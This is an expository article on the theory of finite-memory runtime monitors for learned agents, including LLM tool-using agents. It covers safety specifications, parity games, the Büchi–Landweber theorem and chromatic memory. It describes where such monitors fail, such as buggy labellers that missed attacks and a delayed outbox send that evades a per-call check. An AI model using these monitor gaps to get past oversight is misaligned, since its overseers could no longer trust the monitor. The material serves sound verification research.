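# Finite-memory runtime monitors for learned agents: which omega-regular specifications can be enforced from labelled events

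## Agents, labelled events and infinite behaviours

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another system as it runs and checks its behaviour against a stated rule. An enforcing monitor can also halt the system, or block or replace one of its actions. Firewalls and operating-system access checks have worked this way for decades. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learned agents, which are systems that learn how to choose actions through training instead of having a programmer specify it. Its agents were controllers that learn by trial and error; more recent work puts monitors around language models that call software tools. In both cases it is hard to predict from the agent's parameters what it will do next, so a firm guarantee has to come from outside the agent.

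How much can such a monitor guarantee with finite memory and only a stream of event labels as input? Most of the relevant mathematics comes from the theory of infinite games on graphs. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) traces the underlying problem to Alonzo Church in the 1950s. The problem is to compute a controller that reaches a given goal whatever its environment, which nobody controls, does.

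### From actions to labels

The usual model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, the agent chooses an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. A labelling function *L* assigns each step a label *L*(*s*, *a*), the symbol logged for that event. A run *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, … therefore produces the label sequence *L*(*s*₀, *a*₀), *L*(*s*₁, *a*₁), …

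Papers define the labelling differently. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) labels each state–action pair, as here, with a set of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the step. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) labels states alone. The choice makes little difference, since a set of propositions drawn from a finite stock is one symbol from a larger finite alphabet. It matters more that labelling discards information, because many different steps get the same label.

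For a language-model agent, the labelling function is ordinary code that sorts tool calls into types, and it can have bugs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) describe a recorded run of four calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion, and the deletion. Their labeller records the confirmation as an approval and the deletion as a destructive action, and drops the search and the read. This works for a rule about deletions, but not for a rule about what an agent may do after reading something. Their first version also treated the letters "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, which matched unrelated Slack tools, and it misread some read-only calls. After the team corrected both errors, the share of successful attacks that their monitor flagged on one benchmark rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, with no change to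 the rules.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, separate tests on a call, which their system can evaluate before the call runs, from tests on its result, which it can evaluate only once the call has returned. A monitor can block an action only if it has the action's label before the action runs. Some of their tests also use counters, such as the number of times the agent has used a tool. A labeller with a counter has memory of its own, and anyone who claims that a monitor needs only two or three memory states should count that memory too.

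The running example is an agent with access to private records and outside communication. Each event has one of four labels: *read* (the agent opens a private record), *approve* (an authorised person gives consent), *send* (something goes to an outside recipient) and *other* (everything else). The rule is that after a *read*, no *send* may occur until an *approve* occurs.

The rule adapts an example from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which forbids any sending after a file read; the *approve* label adds an exception. Current tools have similar rules. In a case study in *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent reads database records and then updates a project item on GitHub. The task authorises each call. The system denies the workflow only because the sensitive read comes before the external update, so a check that looks at one call at a time could not make that decision.

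### Safety and bad prefixes

A specification is the set of infinite label sequences that count as acceptable. Real sessions end, but infinite sequences are convenient for agents with no fixed stopping time, and they give "eventually" a clear meaning. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) represent terminating programs as infinite sequences by repeating the final state forever. In the running example, this means repeating the label *other* forever after the session ends.

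In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (1999) call a finite sequence a bad prefix if no infinite continuation of it satisfies the specification. A specification is a safety specification if every sequence that violates it has a bad prefix. The running rule is a safety specification because every violation contains a *read* followed by a *send* with no *approve* between them, and no later event can undo this.

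A three-state finite automaton recognises the bad prefixes of the rule. It starts in *clean* and moves to *tainted* on a *read*, while *approve*, *send* and *other* leave it in *clean*. In *tainted*, an *approve* returns it to *clean*, a *send* moves it to *violated*, and *read* and *other* change nothing. No label leads out of *violated*, and the bad prefixes are exactly the sequences that end there.

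The sequence *read, other, approve, send, send* takes the automaton through *tainted, tainted, clean, clean, clean*, so the sequence is harmless. The sequence *approve, read, send* takes it through *clean, tainted, violated*. These runs show two features of the rule that its English wording leaves partly unclear. An approval given before a read does not permit a send after it, and a single approval after the read permits any number of sends until the next read. A stricter policy, in which every approval permits exactly one send and unused approvals accumulate, is still a safety specification, but no finite automaton recognises its bad prefixes, because the count of unused approvals has no upper limit. Schneider gives a similar case, a variable that must always equal the sum of its earlier values, and expects that real policies will rarely need such unbounded storage.

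The bad-prefix automaton for a rule can be much larger than the rule's original description. Kupferman and Vardi show that a deterministic automaton for the infinite sequences can be converted just by marking the states from which it accepts nothing. The bad-prefix automaton may be exponentially larger than a nondeterministic automaton for the same rule, and doubly exponentially larger than a formula of linear temporal logic (a standard notation with operators such as "always" and "until"). *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?* (2022) works in the opposite direction. It starts with a set of forbidden finite sequences that a finite automaton recognises, and the safety specification then consists of all infinite sequences with no prefix in that set.

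### Omega-regular specifications and liveness

No finite log can show a violation of the requirement that every *read* is eventually followed by an *approve*, since the approval may still come. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness specification by this feature: every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies the specification. Such a specification has no bad prefixes, so its automaton needs a way to accept or reject that doesn't rely on them.

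*Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs* (Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove, 2023) uses parity acceptance. Each transition of a deterministic finite automaton carries a whole number, its priority, and the automaton accepts an infinite sequence if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Two states, *settled* and *pending*, are enough for the demand about approvals. A *read* leads from *settled* to *pending*, and an *approve* leads back. Transitions that end in *settled* have priority 2, and those that end in *pending* have priority 1. If the agent alternates between *read* and *approve* forever, both priorities occur infinitely often, and the automaton accepts because the higher one, 2, is even. If a *read* is followed by *other* forever, only priority 1 occurs infinitely often, so the automaton rejects.

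A set of infinite sequences is omega-regular if some parity automaton recognises it. Omega denotes the first infinite number, which is the length of these sequences. The class includes everything that linear temporal logic can express. It also includes the running rule, which a parity automaton recognises by giving priority 2 to every transition that ends in *clean* or *tainted* and priority 1 to every transition that ends in *violated*.

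Every omega-regular specification *W* is the intersection of a safety specification and a liveness specification. The safety part contains all infinite sequences that have no bad prefix for *W*. The liveness part contains *W* and all sequences that do have one. A sequence in both parts has no bad prefix, so it must be in *W*. The second part is a liveness specification because every continuation of a bad prefix is in it, and every other finite sequence has a continuation in *W*. Both parts are omega-regular, because we can modify the parity automaton for *W* to recognise each of them. A state is dead if the automaton accepts nothing from it. The automaton for the safety part rejects on reaching a dead state, and the automaton for the liveness part accepts on reaching one. Alpern and Schneider used a similar construction for deterministic Büchi automata, which amount to parity automata with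 priorities 1 and 2. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves a mirror-image statement about unions and then takes complements to get the general theorem.

The two demands in the example combine in the same way. The rule "after each *read* an *approve* must come, and no *send* may come before it" is the intersection of the running rule with the demand for an eventual approval, and it is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. An agent that reads a record and then does nothing forever satisfies the running rule but violates the combined one.

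### Arenas, strategies and memory

The automata so far only classify sequences. To determine whether anyone can bring about a good sequence, we also need to model who controls each move. An arena does this with a graph of states and labelled moves in which each state belongs to one of two sides. One side tries to keep the label sequence inside the specification, and the other may make any move the graph allows. The arena has no probabilities, so it includes a move for anything the environment might do, even if the chance is one in a million.

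A strategy is a function that maps the history so far to the next move. It is winning from a state if every infinite play that starts there and follows the strategy satisfies the specification. Histories grow without limit, so a strategy may depend on an unlimited amount of information. A memory structure is a finite automaton whose states, called memory states, summarise the history. A strategy has finite memory if its next move depends only on the current memory state and the current state of the arena.

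Randour's example has one decision point with two exits. Both lead back to it, one through a move labelled *a* and the other through a move labelled *b*. The goal is to produce both labels infinitely often. A strategy without memory fails because it always takes the same exit. One bit of memory is enough, because the strategy can record which label came last and take the other exit.

### The inference and its premises

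One could quickly argue from these definitions that a bounded-memory monitor that reads labels can enforce the specification. The argument is that the specification is omega-regular, and for such specifications a finite-memory winning strategy exists wherever any winning strategy does, by a line of theorems that begins with Büchi and Landweber in 1969.

The step from specification to strategy is a theorem. The step from strategy to monitor needs five premises:

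1. The rule is about label sequences. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) imposes a comparable condition on rewards: the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. Schneider's version is more down to earth. An automaton for "no sending after a read" captures the informal policy only if the label *send* covers every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".
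2. The monitor has a correct model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues need an abstraction that includes everything the real environment can do, though it may be coarse. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remark that practice seldom supplies the knowledge of the dynamics that existing methods assume.
3. The monitor has access to the current state. In the definition that Bouyer and colleagues use, labels alone update the memory, but the choice of a move takes two inputs, the memory state and the state of the arena. A device that receives only labels lacks the second input.
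4. The monitor can stop the relevant actions. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. It is a safety specification, yet no monitor can enforce it by halting a program, because the clock keeps running. Basin and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.
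5. The run starts where success is possible, that is, inside the winning region: the states, paired with the status of the specification, from which the specification can still be guaranteed.

A small change to the running example calls all of them into question. Suppose the mail tool has an outbox. The agent can queue a message at any time, which the log records as *other*. A timer outside the monitor's control later sends whatever is waiting, which the log records as *send*. Now suppose the agent queues a message and then reads a private record. If no approval arrives before the timer fires, the label sequence breaks the rule, although the agent never made a call that the three-state automaton would have flagged.

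A monitor can prevent this by refusing the *read* while a message is waiting. It needs a model that includes the timer, a way to find out whether the outbox is empty (the label *other* does not reveal this), and the power to refuse reads as well as sends. If it starts with a message already in the outbox and a record already open, only an approval can prevent the violation. The dispatch breaks the rule but does no harm, because a message written before the read cannot contain anything from the record. The people who wrote the rule presumably cared about private content leaving the system, but the four labels do not record content.

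## What the Büchi–Landweber theorem and its successors prove

### Church's problem and its solution

Church posed his problem at a summer institute on symbolic logic in 1957, as Montanari (2017) recounts in *The Synthesis Problem*. A circuit receives an infinite sequence of input bits, one at a time, and must produce an output bit for each before the next one arrives. A logical formula specifies which pairs of input and output sequences are acceptable. The task is to build a circuit whose output is acceptable for every input, or to determine that none exists.

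The circuit must produce each output bit before later inputs arrive, which can make a specification impossible to meet even when every input sequence has a correct output. Suppose the first output bit must be 1 if the input ever contains a 1, and 0 otherwise. An opponent who controls the input can defeat any circuit by sending a 0 and waiting for the first output bit. If that bit is 1, the opponent sends zeros forever, and if it is 0, the opponent sends a 1.

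*Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies* (Büchi and Landweber, 1967) treats the problem as a game between two players, here called the controller and the environment. In each round, the environment chooses an input letter, then the controller chooses an output letter based on all the input so far, including that letter. The controller wins if the infinite input and output sequences together satisfy the specification.

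Büchi and Landweber proved that for every omega-regular specification, exactly one side has a winning strategy, and that side has one that a finite automaton can carry out. An algorithm can determine which side wins and construct the automaton. The theorem is usually dated by its journal version, Büchi and Landweber (1969).

Davis had already proved in 1964 that one side always has a winning strategy in a larger class of infinite games, although the axiom of choice yields specifications outside that class for which neither side has one. Büchi and Landweber added that a finite automaton can carry out the winning strategy, which makes the problem solvable by computer. One of their two algorithms lists all finite automata for both sides and checks them one after another. The search ends because one side must have a winning automaton. Büchi and Landweber doubted that the computers of the time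 could carry out a significant part of either algorithm.

Who wins can depend on the order of moves. In each round, the environment's automaton chooses an input letter, and the controller's automaton reads it before answering. If the specification requires each output letter to equal the current input letter, the controller wins by copying, but it would lose in the first round if it had to move first. A monitor that blocks actions also has to move second.

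### From sequences to arenas

In Church's game every letter is available in every round, and the two sequences record everything that has happened. In an arena the available moves depend on the current state, and several moves may carry the same label. Casares and Ohlmann (2025) state the modern form of the theorem in *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives*: in a finite arena with an omega-regular specification, the winner has a winning strategy that a finite automaton can implement by processing the moves of the play.

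Each version translates into the other. Church's game is an arena with two states, one for each side, and one move for each letter. To go the other way, we treat the moves of a finite arena as letters and add a rule that a side loses if it is the first to make a move the arena does not allow. A finite automaton can check that rule, so the specification remains omega-regular.

The two versions differ, however, in what a monitor must observe. In Church's version, the controller's automaton needs only the letters as input, because they determine everything else. In an arena where different moves share a label, the labels may not determine the current state, so the winning strategy may also need the state as input, as in the outbox example.

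### The proof by way of parity games

The original proof is an intricate induction on sets of automaton states. The modern proof, set out in the textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), reduces every omega-regular specification to a parity condition and then shows that the winning player in a parity game needs no memory.

The proof starts with a deterministic parity automaton for the specification, which always exists. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) lists the standard automaton types with the same expressive power, including nondeterministic Büchi and deterministic parity automata. Deterministic Büchi automata are strictly weaker. The automaton must be deterministic because a nondeterministic one may have to guess which labels will come later, and the environment, which chooses some of those labels, can make the guess wrong. The hard part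 of showing that a deterministic automaton exists is McNaughton's theorem of 1966, which turns a nondeterministic Büchi automaton into an equivalent deterministic automaton. Büchi and Landweber also relied on this theorem.

The second step combines the arena with the automaton. Suppose the automaton moves from *q* to δ(*q*, *c*) when it reads the label *c*, and gives that transition the priority *p*(*q*, *c*). The states of the product are pairs (*s*, *q*) of an arena state and an automaton state. For every arena move from *s* to *s*′ with label *c*, the product has a move

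(*s*, *q*) → (*s*′, δ(*q*, *c*)) with priority *p*(*q*, *c*).

The side that owns *s* in the arena also owns (*s*, *q*) in the product. Each play of the arena corresponds to exactly one play of the product. The arena play satisfies the specification if and only if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often in the product play is even, so the labels are no longer needed to determine the winner.

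For the outbox, each product state pairs the outbox (empty or waiting) with the status of the rule (*clean*, *tainted* or *violated*). The controller chooses the agent's actions, and the environment controls the timer and the approver. The controller loses from (waiting, *tainted*), because the timer can fire before any approval arrives. It wins from the other pairs where the rule is not yet violated, provided it does not read a record in (waiting, *clean*) and neither sends nor queues a message in (empty, *tainted*). The ban on queueing is easy to miss, because queueing does not itself break the rule.

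The third step is the positional determinacy of parity games, which means that from every state, one side has a winning strategy that depends only on the current state. Bertrand and colleagues credit Mostowski (1991), Emerson and Jutla (1991) and McNaughton (1993, for finite games) with proving this independently. For finite games, a short induction on the number of states proves it. For simplicity, suppose that the priorities are on the states and that the highest priority *d* is even. If *d* is odd, the two sides exchange roles.

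Let *A* be the set of states from which the controller can force a visit to priority *d*. Remove *A* and solve the smaller game that remains. There are two cases:

- The environment wins nowhere in the smaller game. The controller then wins the whole game: inside *A* it heads for priority *d*, and outside *A* it follows its winning strategy for the smaller game. If the play enters *A* infinitely often, it visits *d* infinitely often, and *d* is even and the highest priority. If not, the play eventually stays in the smaller game, where the controller wins.
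- The environment wins from some set *U* in the smaller game. It also wins from *U* in the full game, because the controller has no move that leads from outside *A* into *A*. Let *B* be the set of states from which the environment can force the play into *U*. The environment wins from all of *B*. Remove *B* and solve the rest by induction. The controller's winning strategies there still work in the full game, since the environment cannot force the play into *B*. If the controller chooses to enter *B*, it loses.

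In both cases the strategies for the separate regions combine into one that looks only at the current state.

The last step converts the positional strategy on the product into a finite-memory strategy on the original arena. The positional strategy assigns a move to each pair (*s*, *q*), so we can carry it out in the original arena by running the automaton alongside the play and looking up the move for the current *s* and *q*. The memory is the automaton state, so the strategy needs at most as many memory states as the automaton has states, however large the arena is. Because the automaton reads labels, updating the memory requires only labels, although choosing a move still requires *s*.

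Randour's example, in which the controller has to produce both *a* and *b* infinitely often, illustrates the whole procedure on a small case. An automaton for this specification has two states, *a-next* and *b-next*. In *a-next* an *a* leads to *b-next*, and in *b-next* a *b* leads back to *a-next*. Any other label leaves the state unchanged. The return to *a-next* has priority 2 and every other transition has priority 1, so the automaton accepts exactly when it returns to *a-next* infinitely often, which requires infinitely many occurrences of both labels. The arena has a single decision point, so the product has two, one for each automaton state. The positional strategy takes the exit *a* in *a-next* and the exit *b* in *b-next*. The automaton state is the one bit of memory that the controller needs in the arena.

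Random choice can replace the bit of memory if certainty is not required. A strategy that picks an exit at random each time produces both labels infinitely often with probability 1. *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (Horn, 2009) cites a theorem by Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger that random choice can replace memory in this way whenever a satisfied condition stays satisfied if further labels also occur infinitely often. The guarantee is weaker because the sequence in which *a* repeats forever remains possible.

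### Appearance records and Zielonka trees

The automaton in the proof gives an upper bound on memory, which may be far above what is needed. The first precise counts of the memory needed were for Muller conditions, which depend only on which labels occur infinitely often in a sequence. "Both *a* and *b* occur infinitely often" is a Muller condition, but the running example's rule about reads and sends is not, because it depends on the order of events and a single violation makes the whole sequence unacceptable.

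In *Trees, Automata, and Games* (1982), Gurevich and Harrington wanted a readable proof of Rabin's 1969 theorem on the logic of infinite trees, and for this they needed strategies with limited memory. The memory they used is a list of the labels in order of most recent appearance. They called it the "later appearance record", and later authors call it the latest appearance record. McNaughton had proposed the idea in 1965 in a flawed attempt to solve Church's problem. Whenever a label occurs, it moves to one end of the list. In the textbook version by Bertrand and colleagues it moves to the front, so if the list is (4, 1, 2, 3) and the label 2 occurs, the list becomes (2, 4, 1, 3). Gurevich and Harrington proved that the winner needs to know only this list and what can still happen in the game. They called the theorem "Forgetful Determinacy" because the winner can forget the rest of the history.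 The theorem also holds for infinite arenas.

To see why the list is enough, suppose that exactly *k* labels occur infinitely often. After some time only those labels appear, and they fill the first *k* places of the list. From then on no label moves to the front from beyond place *k*, but moves from place *k* itself happen infinitely often. At each of those moves, the first *k* places contain exactly the set that decides the game. We can therefore turn the list into a parity automaton by giving each move to the front from place *j* the priority 2*j* if the set in the first *j* places satisfies the condition, and 2*j* − 1 if it does not.

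With *d* labels there are *d*! possible lists, even if the condition is very simple. Three labels give 6 lists, and ten give 3,628,800.

Zielonka (1998) replaced the list with a tree built from the condition. The root is the set of all labels. If a node's set satisfies the condition, its children are the largest subsets that violate it, and vice versa. A node whose set has no such subsets is a leaf.

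Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz (1997) showed how to compute the controller's exact memory requirement from the tree, as Horn explains. Each leaf gets the number 1. A node that satisfies the condition gets the sum of its children's numbers, and a node that violates it gets the largest of them. The number at the root is enough memory states for the controller to win in every arena where it can win, and in some arena it cannot win with fewer.

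One example condition on three labels, *a*, *b* and *c*, is that exactly two of them occur infinitely often. The root {*a*, *b*, *c*} violates the condition. Its children are the three pairs, which satisfy it, and each pair's children are two single labels, which violate it. Each single label has the value 1. The value of a pair is the sum of its children's values, 1 + 1 = 2, and the value of the root is the largest of its children's values, 2. The controller therefore needs two memory states. For the environment, which wants the condition to fail, the sum and the maximum are swapped. Each pair then has the value 1 and the root has the value 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the environment needs three memory states.

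The sums and maxima reflect what each player has to remember. Within the pair {*a*, *b*}, the controller must make both labels recur, so it needs a memory state for each. It must eventually settle on one pair, but the part of the arena it is in can determine which, so the same two memory states work for all three pairs. The environment wins if all three labels recur or if only one does. To make all three recur, it must keep the play from settling into any pair, and it uses one memory state for each pair.

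The tree also gives a parity automaton, with one state for each path from the root to a leaf. The example has six such paths, so its automaton is no smaller than the appearance record. Bertrand and colleagues analyse a condition on four labels for which the record has 24 states, the tree automaton has 6, and the controller needs only 3 memory states. The automaton is larger than the memory because it must classify every label sequence correctly, while the memory only has to support one winning strategy for one side. The exact count assumes that the memory can read the moves themselves, and a memory that reads only labels may need more states.

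If no node in a Muller condition's Zielonka tree has more than one child, both sides' memory counts are 1, which means neither side needs memory. The Muller conditions with this property are exactly the parity conditions, so a proof that eliminates memory altogether has to end in a parity game. Bertrand and colleagues warn that memory requirements can differ depending on whether labels are on states or on moves, so a published count is safe to use only with the labelling it was proved for.

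In 2025, Casares and Ohlmann showed how to compute the exact number of memory states that an omega-regular specification requires, which until recently nobody knew how to do in general. Given a deterministic parity automaton for the specification, deciding whether *k* states are enough is in NP, so a computer can quickly verify that they are if it is given a suitable certificate. They also proved that the number required is the same for finite and infinite arenas.

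### The cost of starting from temporal logic

People seldom write specifications as parity automata. They are more likely to write a formula of linear temporal logic, which must then be translated. The usual translation first builds a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which may be exponentially larger than the formula. Making it deterministic adds a second exponential. Casares (2025), in *Transition-Based vs Stated-Based Acceptance for Automata over Infinite Words*, gives the best bound for this step, which is at most about (1.65*n*)ⁿ states for a deterministic automaton equivalent to a Büchi automaton with *n* states. Colcombet and Zdanowski proved in 2009 that the construction behind this bound is optimal in the worst case. The construction produces a deterministic Rabin automaton, and converting that to a parity automaton can add more states.

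For *n* = 10 the bound is about 1.5 trillion states, but a monitor needs only 41 bits to record which state it is in. Even for *n* = 1,000, where the bound has more than 3,000 digits, the current state fits in about 1.3 kilobytes. The harder task, which comes before monitoring starts, is to solve a game on the product of this automaton with the arena and store the resulting strategy in a usable form.

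Most rules people would want to impose on an agent are far from the worst case. The rule in the running example needs three automaton states, and the rule that an *approve* must eventually follow every *read* needs two. Long conjunctions of such rules are more of a concern. If each of 20 independent rules needs two states, the obvious combined automaton has 2²⁰ states, about a million. Storing the current state takes 20 bits, but the game becomes about a million times larger.

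### Which side wins

The theorem is about a game with complete information, in which both sides know the arena and see every move. The environment may do anything that the arena allows. The theorem guarantees that for each starting state, one side can force a win, and that side may be the environment.

What counts as the environment depends on what is being built. Someone who designs a controller chooses the agent's actions, so the agent is on the controller's side. A monitor does not choose what a learned agent will try next, so the safe way to model the agent is as part of the environment, together with the timer, the approver and everyone else. The monitor's only moves are the interventions it can make.

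Whether a monitor can enforce the specification that an *approve* must eventually follow every *read* depends on which events it controls. If it can block reads, it wins by blocking all of them, although this makes the agent less useful as an assistant. If it can neither block reads nor produce approvals, the environment wins, because the agent can read a record and an approval may never follow.

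More memory would not help the monitor in that second game, because a winning strategy for the environment defeats every monitor strategy, including those that store the entire history. For omega-regular specifications under complete information, a monitor that cannot win with finite memory cannot win at all. To change the result, a designer has to give the monitor more power to intervene, justify a narrower model of what the environment can do, start from a different state or weaken the specification. When the monitor loses, the algorithm constructs the environment's winning strategy as a finite automaton, which the designer can use as a worked-out attack to diagnose the problem.

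## Memory that is updated from labels alone

In the proof of the Büchi–Landweber theorem, the automaton that serves as the controller's memory reads only labels. A team can therefore build this memory from the specification before it knows where the agent will run. However, memory that also reads the exact moves can be much smaller.

### The update and the choice of move

A finite-memory strategy consists of two functions. The update function computes the next memory state after each event, and the next-move function picks a move when it is the controller's turn. Let *M* be the set of memory states, *C* the set of labels, *S* the set of arena states and *E* the set of moves. Bouyer and colleagues call the memory chromatic, after the game-theoretic word "colour" for a label, if the functions have these inputs:

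- update: *M* × *C* → *M*
- next move: *S* × *M* → *E*

In general memory, which Randour calls "chaotic", the update function has the form *M* × *E* → *M*, so two moves with the same label can update the memory differently. The next-move function is the same for both kinds of memory.

In the outbox example, the log records both queueing a message and looking up the weather as *other*. General memory could change state on the first and not on the second, but chromatic memory must treat them alike. The winning strategy from the previous section still uses chromatic memory, with states *clean*, *tainted* and *violated*. Whether it opens a record in *clean* depends on the outbox, and it can use that information only because the next-move function receives the arena state through the input *S*. "Chromatic" describes only the memory update, so the theorems about chromatic memory do not cover a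 monitor that has no access to the current state.

Counting memory states also leaves out the size of the next-move function, which in its simplest form is a table with an entry for every pair of an arena state and a memory state. Randour points out that two strategies with one memory state each can differ greatly in how hard they are to explain or implement. The count can also make a simple strategy look complex. A strategy that must go round a loop *N* times before moving on needs *N* + 1 memory states, but a programmer would write it with one counter.

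### One memory structure for every arena

Removing the priorities from the parity automaton in the previous section's proof gives a chromatic memory structure. This structure works for both sides in every arena, including infinite ones, because positional determinacy holds there too. Only the next-move function depends on the arena.

When a developer gives the agent a new tool whose events fit the existing labels, the arena changes. The developer has to solve the game again to get a new next-move function, but can keep the memory structure. General memory cannot be reused this way, because its update function refers to the moves of one particular arena.

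Bouyer and colleagues show that, when infinite arenas are allowed, a specification with a suitable finite chromatic structure for each arena has a single structure that works for all of them. If every structure failed in some arena, we could place those arenas side by side and treat them as one large arena, in which no structure would work. Casares (2021), in *On the Minimisation of Transition-Based Rabin Automata and the Chromatic Memory Requirements*, gives a finite version for Muller conditions. Only finitely many structures have fewer than *k* states, so if each fails in some arena, they all fail in a finite arena where the environment first chooses one of those arenas.

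### The converse theorem

Bouyer and colleagues also proved the converse, that a specification is omega-regular if one chromatic memory structure is enough for both sides in all arenas, finite and infinite. "Enough" means that each side has a single strategy, based on this memory, that wins from every state from which that side can win. Colcombet and Niwiński had proved a special case in 2006, that a specification is a parity condition if neither side needs memory and adding or removing a finite prefix never changes whether a sequence is acceptable.

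The proof must construct a parity automaton using only the assumption that the memory is sufficient. Its main technique is to suppose that the memory structure fails to separate two histories that require different moves, and then to build an arena in which a player using that memory therefore loses a winnable game.

The residual of a finite label sequence is the set of continuations that satisfy the specification after it. The running example's rule has three residuals, one for each state of its automaton. If the memory is enough, then for any two sequences *u* and *v* that lead to the same memory state, one residual must contain the other. Otherwise, each sequence would have an acceptable continuation that is unacceptable after the other. We could then build an arena in which *u* and *v* start from different states and arrive at the same decision point, with those two continuations as its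 exits. Winning would be possible from both starting states but would require different exits, and a controller with the same memory state in both cases would take the same exit.

The nested residuals also cannot shrink forever. If they did, we could give the decision point infinitely many exits, each acceptable up to some link of the chain and unacceptable after it. Whichever exit the strategy takes, the strategy loses after some sequence further along the chain. If the residuals grew forever, the same construction with the environment choosing at the decision point would give a contradiction. A nested family with no infinite chain in either direction is finite, and the memory has finitely many states, so the specification has finitely many residuals.

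A specification can have finitely many residuals without being omega-regular. For example, some specifications that ignore finite prefixes are not omega-regular, though each has only one residual. The rest of the proof therefore concerns cycles, which are label sequences that take the memory from some state *m* back to *m*. After a given history, a cycle is good if repeating it forever satisfies the specification, and bad otherwise. Suppose that some infinite sequence of bad cycles on *m* satisfied the specification. In an arena with one decision point and one exit for each of these cycles, all leading back to that point, the controller could win by taking the cycles in the right order. However, the memory is in state *m* at every visit, so a strategy based on it takes the same exit each time, repeats one bad cycle forever and loses. Bad cycles on the same memory state can therefore only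 combine into sequences that violate the specification. If the environment chooses the exit instead, the same argument shows that good cycles can only combine into sequences that satisfy it.

For example, a specification may require that *a* and *b* both occur infinitely often. With a single memory state, repeating only *a* or only *b* is a bad cycle, but alternating them is acceptable, so one state is not enough. With the states *a-next* and *b-next*, a bad cycle on *a-next* never contains an *a*, so any combination of such cycles is also bad.

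Bouyer and colleagues then take the product of the memory structure with the automaton whose states are the residuals. They rank the product's transitions by which cycles prevail when good and bad ones mix, which is possible because cycles combine consistently. With these ranks as priorities, the product becomes a parity automaton that recognises the specification.

The argument uses only arenas where just one side has choices. It follows that if some chromatic structure is enough for each side playing alone, then some chromatic structure, possibly a larger one, is enough for both sides when they play each other. One-player arenas are much easier to analyse, so this gives a practical way to prove that finite memory is enough.

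### Specifications outside the theorem

Bouyer and colleagues cite finitary Büchi conditions, which Chatterjee and Fijalkow studied, to show that the assumption about both sides is necessary. Such a condition might require that *approve* keeps occurring and that the gaps between approvals have an upper limit, which may differ from run to run. It is not omega-regular, yet the controller needs no memory for it in any arena. The environment, however, may need infinite memory. For example, an arena might have a state where the environment picks any number *n*, an approval arrives *n* steps later, and the play returns to that state. To defeat the condition, the environment has to pick larger and larger numbers. With finite memory, it can pick only finitely many different numbers at that state, so the gaps stay bounded.

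Someone who builds a monitor cares about the monitor's memory, not the environment's. The converse theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that a finite-memory monitor can enforce some rules that are not omega-regular.

More specifications qualify if the arena is finite. A mean-payoff condition, such as a limit on the long-run average cost of the agent's tool calls, can require infinite memory in an infinite arena, but neither side needs memory for it in a finite one.

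The theorem also assumes that labels are on moves. Bouyer and colleagues mention a condition with infinitely many priorities that requires memory when labels are on moves, but not when they are on states. Berthon and Le Roux (2026) studied labels on states in *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices*. For specifications that ignore finite prefixes and use finitely many labels, they proved that neither side needs memory exactly when the specification is a parity condition on pairs of consecutive labels.

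Their example requires the sequence to alternate between *a* and *b* from some point on. With one state and two exits labelled *a* and *b*, the controller needs one bit of memory to record the last label. It needs no memory if the labels are on states instead, because the current state shows the last label and the controller can follow the rule "go to *b* from *a*, and to *a* from *b*". The monitor must still be able to read that state.

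### What it costs to read only labels

In his 2008 doctoral thesis, Eryk Kopczyński conjectured that chromatic memory never needs more states than general memory. He had an exponential-time algorithm that computes how many states a prefix-independent omega-regular specification needs with chromatic memory. If the conjecture had been true, the algorithm would also have computed the number of states needed with general memory.

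Casares refuted the conjecture with the condition that exactly two of *n* labels occur infinitely often. The Zielonka tree calculation in the previous section gives two general memory states for *n* = 3 and for every larger *n*, but chromatic memory needs *n* states.

An arena for the labels *a*, *b* and *c* shows why the third state is needed. The environment first chooses one of the three pairs of labels, and the play then stays in that pair's part of the arena. In the part for *a* and *b*, the controller repeatedly chooses between a loop labelled *aa* and a loop labelled *bb*. The other two parts work the same way. The controller wins by alternating between its two loops. One bit of general memory is enough, because it can record which of the two loops came last, whatever their labels.

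Suppose a chromatic memory with two states were enough. When the controller takes the loop *aa*, it must return in the other memory state, or it would take *aa* forever. If *a* left both memory states unchanged or swapped them, two occurrences of *a* would restore the original state. Therefore *a* must send both memory states to a single state, and the same is true of *b* and *c*. With three labels and two memory states, two of the labels must lead to the same state. In the part of the arena for those two labels, the memory is always in that state when the controller has to choose, so the controller takes the same loop forever and loses. A third memory state solves the problem because the memory can then record the last label.

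More generally, Casares proved that the number of chromatic memory states a Muller condition requires equals the number of states in the smallest deterministic Rabin automaton for it, with acceptance defined on transitions. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs of sets (*E*, *F*), and it accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, some element of *E* occurs infinitely often and every element of *F* occurs only finitely often.

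One direction holds because the controller is known to need no memory in games with a Rabin condition, so the automaton can serve as its memory. For the other direction, Casares shows that a sufficient memory structure can always be given a Rabin condition that makes it recognise the specification. This is possible if two bad cycles that share a state always combine into a bad cycle, which is the controller's half of the argument about cycles in the converse theorem. The proof does not need the environment's half, which is why the result involves Rabin automata and not parity automata.

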